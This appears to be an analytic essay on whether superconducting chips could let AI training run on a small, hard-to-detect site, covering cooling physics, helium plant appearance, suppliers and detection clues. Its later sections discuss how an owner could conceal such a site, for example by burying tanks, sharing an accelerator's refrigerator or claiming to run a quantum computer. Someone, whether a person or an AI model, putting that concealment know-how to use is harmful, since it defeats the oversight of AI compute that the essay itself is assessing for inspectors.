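A Josephson junction, the switch in these computers, consists of two superconductors with a very thin barrier between them. A small current crosses the barrier without resistance. If the current exceeds a critical value, typically around 100 microamperes, the junction emits a pulse of about a millivolt that lasts a picosecond or two. Quantum mechanics fixes the product of the pulse's voltage and duration at 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds. In the simplest designs, a pulse during a clock cycle stands for a one and no pulse stands for a zero.

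The energy of one switching event is roughly the critical current times that fixed amount:

10⁻⁴ A × 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ V·s ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

Published values are similar. *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics* (2026) gives 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and Holmes and Van Sciver's *Refrigeration Systems for Quantum, Cryogenic Computing* (2021) gives about 10⁻¹⁸. Some designs use less energy. *Cryogenic Electronics and Quantum Information Processing* (2022), part of IRDS, an industry roadmap for chip technology, lists 6.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for a design powered by alternating current and 4.3 × 10⁻²² for a design that changes state gradually, although each gate in the second design then takes about 50 picoseconds.

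Cooling a computer doesn't reduce the total energy required by Landauer's limit. The minimum energy for erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so it is 75 times lower at 4 K than at 300 K, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 watts to remove one watt of heat at 4 K, which brings the total back to the room-temperature minimum. Any saving has to come from junctions and wires that waste less energy than transistors and copper.

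Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) estimate in *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* that a superconducting chip uses about 100 times less power than a conventional chip while running at 20 times the clock frequency. If both chips do the same work in each cycle, the superconducting chip uses about 2,000 times less energy per operation, excluding cooling.

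### Circuit size and memory

The largest working superconducting logic circuit has about 0.8 million junctions, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. The record did not change between the survey *Superconductor electronic logic family metrics and comparisons* (Holmes and Tzimpragos, 2023) and an October 2025 talk published as *Large-scale Superconductor Electronics* (Holmes, 2026).

The power supply is one obstacle. Traditional designs feed each junction a steady current, so a million junctions need about 35 amperes. Holmes and Tzimpragos put the practical limit at about one ampere per chip. Alternating current avoids this problem because it can pass through many parts of a circuit in series, but engineers haven't yet powered more than a million junctions that way. *Unconventional compute methods and future challenges for superconducting digital computing* describes many competing designs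 that differ in their clocks, power supplies and memory cells. Holmes lists more than 20 and sees no clear winner.

Memory is further behind. In 2022, according to IRDS, nobody had demonstrated even one megabyte on a single superconducting chip. Imec, a Belgian research centre, is developing a denser manufacturing process, described by Kundu and colleagues:

| | 5-nanometre transistors | Imec's superconducting process |
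|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 2 GHz | 30 GHz |
| Switches per square millimetre | 170 million | 4 million |
| On-chip memory per square centimetre | 450 MB | 4 MB |

Imec has made and measured the basic parts, including junctions, wires and capacitors. The computer exists only as a model, with 64 processors on a board at 4 K and 2 terabytes of ordinary memory chips nearby at 77 K. Kundu and colleagues calculate that the board would train GPT-type models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as 64 H100s.

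That result depends on a generous assumption about memory. The comparison with H100s gives each processor 16 terabytes of data a second from main memory, 34 times the 0.47 terabytes a second in the basic design. At the lower rate, the processors would spend most of their time waiting for data. Kundu and colleagues leave the power breakdown to future work, so the paper provides evidence about speed but little about a site's electricity use.

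Holmes estimates that the full board would need about 5 × 10¹¹ junctions on 1,200 chips, along with about five new technologies. Some of the memory chips would need 500 million junctions each. If the largest circuit doubled in size every year, which Holmes calls challenging, it would reach 500 million junctions around 2034.

Two of the imec researchers, Anna and Quentin Herr, later helped found the start-up Snowcap Compute. According to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025), the company expects 25 times the performance per watt of the best current chips, including cooling. This is a forecast for a machine that nobody has built. In June 2025 the company planned its first basic chip for the end of 2026 and full systems later.

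### The price of cold

The second law of thermodynamics sets the minimum electricity for cooling. Heat Q at temperature T carries entropy Q ÷ T, and a refrigerator can't destroy entropy. For each watt it takes in at 4 K, it has to release at least 300 ÷ 4 = 75 watts at 300 K. One of those watts is the original heat, and the electricity supply provides the rest:

(300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 watts per watt removed.

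This is the ideal cryogenic specific power. Real refrigerators need at least three times as much, and small ones need far more. The last column shows how much heat each type could remove with 1.5 MW of electricity.

| Refrigerator | Cooling capacity | Specific power | Heat removed with 1.5 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, at 4 K | – | 74 W/W | 20 kW |
| Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN | 18 kW at 4.5 K | 230 W/W | 6.5 kW |
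| HERA accelerator, Hamburg | 6.8 kW at 4.4 K | 280 W/W | 5.4 kW |
| Commercial plants, IRDS survey | 120 W to 1 kW at 4.5 K | 315–688 W/W, median 514 | 2.9 kW |
| Small coolers, IRDS survey | 0.08 to 2.7 W at 4.2 K | 3,820–37,500 W/W, median 7,400 | 0.2 kW |

The CERN value comes from Claudet's *LHC Cryogenics design and operation*, which gives 4.2 MW for one refrigerator. Other CERN figures are close. The magazine CERN Courier reports 32 MW for the whole system's 144 kW of cooling, or 222 watts per watt, and CERN's *P18* gives 4.5 MW for one plant, or 250 watts per watt. The HERA value comes from Lebrun's *Cryogenics and the use of superfluid helium in high-energy particle accelerators* (2026). Claudet says a plant's efficiency relative to the ideal depends mainly on its size, which is why CERN's plants do better than any in the IRDS survey. For a plant that removes a few kilowatts, 350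 watts per watt is a reasonable assumption.

If cooling takes 350 watts per watt of heat removed, imec's 2,000-fold saving on the chip shrinks to about sixfold. A count of junctions gives a similar result. Imec's circuit for one multiplication and addition (two FLOPs) has about 8,000 junctions. If each junction switched once and used 6.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, the circuit would use 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per FLOP, or about 0.1 picojoules after cooling. An H100's arithmetic takes 0.52 picojoules per FLOP, about five times as much. If only a fifth of the junctions switched, the advantage would be about 27-fold, close to Snowcap's forecast.

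Cooling can erase a superconducting chip's efficiency advantage. *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026) presents SPINIC, a superconducting chip that imitates the pulses of brain cells. Before cooling is counted, it performs 93,184 billion operations per second per watt. If cooling takes 300 watts for each watt the chip uses, this falls to 311 billion, compared with 474 billion for Tianjic, a conventional brain-inspired chip from 2020. The paper calls the factor of 300 deliberately exaggerated, but it is about what a good large plant achieves. On a typical small cooler, SPINIC would manage only about 13 billion. These chips don't run ordinary language models, so the comparison is useful only for showing the effect of cooling.

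Supporters of the technology expect large machines to be more efficient. According to an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, a superconducting computer becomes more efficient than a conventional one, cooling included, at around 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Frontier training runs operate at thousands of times that rate. Large refrigerators are indeed more efficient, but a plant gains little more from size once it removes several kilowatts of heat.

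### Fitting a 150 MW run into 1.5 MW

Suppose a developer wanted to repeat Grok 3's training on a site that drew 1.5 MW instead of 150 MW, a facility-level multiplier of 100. If the refrigerator used all of that power, everything at 4 K could give off only

1,500,000 W ÷ 350 ≈ 4,300 W.

This is less than a quarter of what one LHC refrigerator can remove. Within that limit, the cold circuits would have to match 100,000 H100s, which perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second at 35% utilisation. The circuits could therefore use about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per FLOP, enough to switch about 1,800 junctions. Imec's arithmetic circuit has about 4,000 junctions per FLOP, so fewer than half could switch for each FLOP, and no energy would be left for on-chip memory or control circuits.

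Heat also leaks in through the wiring, which Joshi (2025) calls "the curse of interconnects" in *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute*, a talk from the US defence research agency DARPA. In one design that Holmes cites, a cable carrying 10 gigabits a second from room temperature down to 4 K brings in 31 milliwatts. The heat from about 138,000 such cables would use up the entire 4,300 W. At the training speed that imec projects, the run would take roughly 23,000 superconducting processors. Each could then have only six cables, which together carry 60 gigabits a second, about 1/450 of the rate at which an H100 reads its memory.

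Main memory therefore can't stay at room temperature if the processors reach it through cables like these. Imec's solution is to keep it at 77 K, where cooling is much cheaper. Even so, the memory alone could exceed the budget. The run would need about 360 of imec's boards, each designed to move 30 terabytes a second to and from memory. If the memory used 4.6 picojoules per bit, as in an Nvidia A100, it would give off about 400 kW at full speed. The best plants in the IRDS survey need 7.2 watts to remove a watt at 80 K, so the memory and its cooling would draw

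400 kW × (1 + 7.2) ≈ 3.3 MW,

more than twice the whole site's allowance. Training wouldn't use the full speed all the time, and cold memory chips should need less energy. But at a quarter of full speed, the memory would still take over half of the 1.5 MW.

Signals that leave the cold area need amplifying from millivolts to around a volt, which uses more power. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unconventional hardware, reports that cooling and support electronics usually use much more energy than the junctions. A multiplier of 100 would therefore require large improvements in memory and links as well as logic.

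### What a helium plant looks like

Refrigerators that reach 4 K compress helium gas at room temperature, cool it in heat exchangers, and let it expand through small turbines, which cools it further. The LHC's surface sites are a good guide to how such plants look from outside, although CERN built them to cool magnets.

The most visible part of CERN's Point 18 is its storage: 3,000 cubic metres of helium gas at 20 bar, 240 cubic metres of liquid helium and 100 cubic metres of liquid nitrogen. Lebrun lists gas vessels of 250 cubic metres and liquid helium tanks of 120 cubic metres, so the site's helium storage is equivalent to 12 gas vessels and two liquid tanks. If a gas vessel were 3.5 metres across, it would be about 26 metres long and easy to see in a commercial satellite image.

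The machinery is less conspicuous. According to Bradu's *LHC refrigerators at 4.5K*, each LHC refrigerator has five screw compressors, which raise the pressure from 1 to 19 bar. The heat exchangers and ten turbines sit inside a large insulated steel vessel called the cold box. Compressors and cold boxes can both go indoors, and at HERA one hall held three refrigerators.

Almost all the heat leaves through the compressors, mostly in their oil. Claudet's diagrams show about 500 cubic metres of cooling water an hour for one 4.2 MW station, with a specified supply temperature of 23 °C. Many AI servers can use warmer water, so a helium plant is more likely to need cooling towers or chillers. But a site drawing 1.5 MW would need no more of this equipment than a hospital, and only its tanks would look unusual.

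A computer would also need fewer tanks than the LHC, whose 135 tonnes of helium fill 27 kilometres of magnets and pipes. If a compact machine held 10 cubic metres of liquid helium, two of the 250-cubic-metre vessels could hold all of it as warm gas. The vessels look much like propane tanks from above, and an owner could bury them or put them under a roof.

An operator could also put the computer underground. CERN's engineers placed part of each refrigerator for LEP, the collider that preceded the LHC, about 100 metres down, next to the machine. If the whole refrigerator had been on the surface, the weight of the returning helium vapour would have raised the temperature by 0.2 K. With an underground computer, the compressors' heat would still have to reach the surface.

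### Can the owner buy cold instead?

Trucking in liquid helium instead of running a refrigerator on site isn't practical at the scale of the example. Evaporating one litre of liquid helium absorbs about 2.6 kilojoules, so 4,300 W of heat would boil away about 143,000 litres a day. At that rate, Point 18's two liquid tanks would be empty in less than two days. A facility of this size has to recool its helium on site, and after the first filling it should need deliveries only to replace leaks.

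Liquid nitrogen is cheaper and easier to deliver, but at 77 K it is too warm for these junctions. It could cool ordinary chips designed for low temperatures. Joshi compares a 5 MW data centre with a nitrogen-cooled one that gives off only 111 kW. This requires chips that use 45 times less power when cold, while Joshi describes the demonstrated gain as more than tenfold. The cold site would use about 18,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, or 50 tonnes (two or three road tankers) a day. The nitrogen would cost as much as the 5 MW of electricity. Most of the site's power use would move to the factory that makes the nitrogen, and an inspector might notice the tankers.

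### Who makes the refrigerators

Air Liquide of France and Linde of Germany dominate the market for large helium refrigerators, and each built four of the LHC's eight. Air Liquide's *Helium refrigeration around 4.5 K* describes custom plants from 500 W to more than 30 kW for accelerators, fusion reactors and synchrotrons (ring-shaped accelerators often used as X-ray sources). Linde's *Helium refrigeration system* describes standard models as well as special ones for laboratories such as CERN. The maker designs a large plant for a particular use, so it normally knows the customer and what the plant is meant to cool. It would have reason to question an order from an unknown company with no accelerator.

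These records have gaps. A buyer could order the compressors separately, because they resemble those in ordinary industrial refrigeration. Other manufacturers also have some of the skills, and a determined state could probably develop the rest. Lebrun reports that the Japanese company IHI and a Czech consortium both built cold compressors for CERN's programme.

Tracking sales would also miss reused plants, so inspectors would need to track existing plants as well. Two of HERA's three refrigerators now cool an X-ray laser in Hamburg. In the United States, Brookhaven National Laboratory bought a 25 kW plant for an accelerator that the government later cancelled, then used it for a different one. At 350 watts per watt, a plant of that size could cool nearly six machines like the one in the example without any new order.

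Raw materials are a weaker clue. Snowcap's chips use niobium titanium nitride, and The Star reports that key ingredients come from Brazil and Canada. But a chip needs only very thin layers of the compound, and niobium is also used in many kinds of steel. Helium deliveries are a better clue, although IRDS puts low-temperature physics at only about 4% of world helium consumption, so a few tonnes could easily go unnoticed among other uses. Plants without the most advanced equipment could make the chips, because imec's process uses lithography suited to 28- and 40-nanometre chips.

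### Less power, rarer equipment

At 1.5 MW, a site would be well below the usual floor for satellite detection and every power threshold in the proposed American grid rules. An analyst would have to look for an unusual type of plant instead of a large load, which could help inspectors. About 180,000 American commercial buildings have chillers like those of a 1 MW data centre. By contrast, there are probably only hundreds of large helium plants in the world, mostly at well-known laboratories, so inspectors could visit all of them.

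This advantage depends on having a good list. Nobody has published a test of whether satellite images can reveal unknown helium plants, and a few tanks beside a warehouse are weak evidence of one. Purchase records, former employees of the makers and the histories of old plants would probably be more useful than images.

The machines that engineers might realistically build first would be easier to find, because they would combine rare equipment with a large power draw. Suppose the Grok 3 site replaced only its chips, and the new ones were six times as efficient including cooling. The chips account for 57.5% of IT power. If ordinary cooling shrank in proportion, the site would draw

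150 MW × (0.425 + 0.575 ÷ 6) ≈ 78 MW.

About 14 MW of this would go to the superconducting chips and their refrigeration, enough to remove 41 kW of heat at 4 K. That much cooling would take more than two LHC refrigerators. With Snowcap's factor of 25, the site would still draw about 67 MW.

### Accelerators, gas plants and quantum computers

Several kinds of site have similar equipment. Accelerators and fusion experiments are the closest match because they use the same kind of helium refrigerator. But they usually have a long tunnel, a ring or a large experimental hall, and scientists who publish their results. A secret computer could share an accelerator's refrigerator, and 4 kW of extra cooling would be hard to notice at a laboratory that already uses tens of kilowatts.

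Plants that liquefy helium or separate air into its gases also have compressors, cold boxes and storage tanks. They sell what they make, so full tankers regularly leave the site. A computing site would instead receive deliveries, and only a few of them.

Quantum computing sites may become the hardest to distinguish, though today's machines are small. *First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources* (2025) reports a peak of 30 kW for a superconducting machine with 20 qubits (the quantum version of bits), which fits into an ordinary computing centre. Cooling takes about 80% of the power of such machines, according to Physics Today's *How much electricity does a quantum computer need*. *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2026) reports that a typical quantum refrigerator provides only watts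 of cooling at 4 K. This is about a thousandth of what the 1.5 MW example needs.

Larger quantum computers could need far more cooling. *Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2025) estimates that the control electronics for 1,000 qubits would need 30 to 40 W of cooling if they were moved inside the refrigerator. At that rate, a million qubits would need 30 to 40 kW. If the electronics are near 4 K, that is about as much cooling as two LHC plants provide. The paper considers shared plants like those at national laboratories, and suggests that total power could eventually reach gigawatts. The owner of a superconducting AI computer could plausibly claim that it was a quantum computer of this kind. Many quantum processors also need temperatures of a few hundredths of a kelvin, and reaching them usually takes helium-3, which is scarce. Records of helium-3 purchases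 could help to check the owner's claim, but only an inspection would settle it.

How useful the helium plant is as a clue depends on size. The next table assumes that the facility-level multiplier is 100, that refrigeration takes 350 watts of power per watt of heat removed, and that all the power goes to refrigeration.

| Run on H100s | Power at the new site | Heat removed at 4 K | Comparable plant |
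|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, 5 MW | 0.05 MW | 140 W | University helium liquefier |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 MW | 0.5 MW | 1.4 kW | Small accelerator |
| Grok 3 site, 150 MW | 1.5 MW | 4.3 kW | Most of one HERA refrigerator |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, 500 MW | 5 MW | 14 kW | Most of one LHC refrigerator |

The top row is somewhat optimistic for the owner, because small plants are less efficient. As helium plants get smaller, they probably stop being distinctive somewhere between 1 kW and 100 W of cooling, which takes about 500 kW to 50 kW of electricity. Air Liquide's custom range starts at 500 W, and many universities and hospitals use smaller standard machines. A 10²⁶ run would therefore still need a noticeable plant, but the plant for a 10²⁵ run could be mistaken for a physics department's.

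An owner could also avoid a large plant by buying many small coolers. Holmes and Van Sciver give up to 2 W of cooling for each, at about 5,000 W of electricity per watt of cooling. Removing 1.4 kW would take about 700 coolers and 7 MW, which is 14 times what one large plant would need but still below the usual floor for satellite detection. The size of the order would look suspicious, even if no single cooler did.
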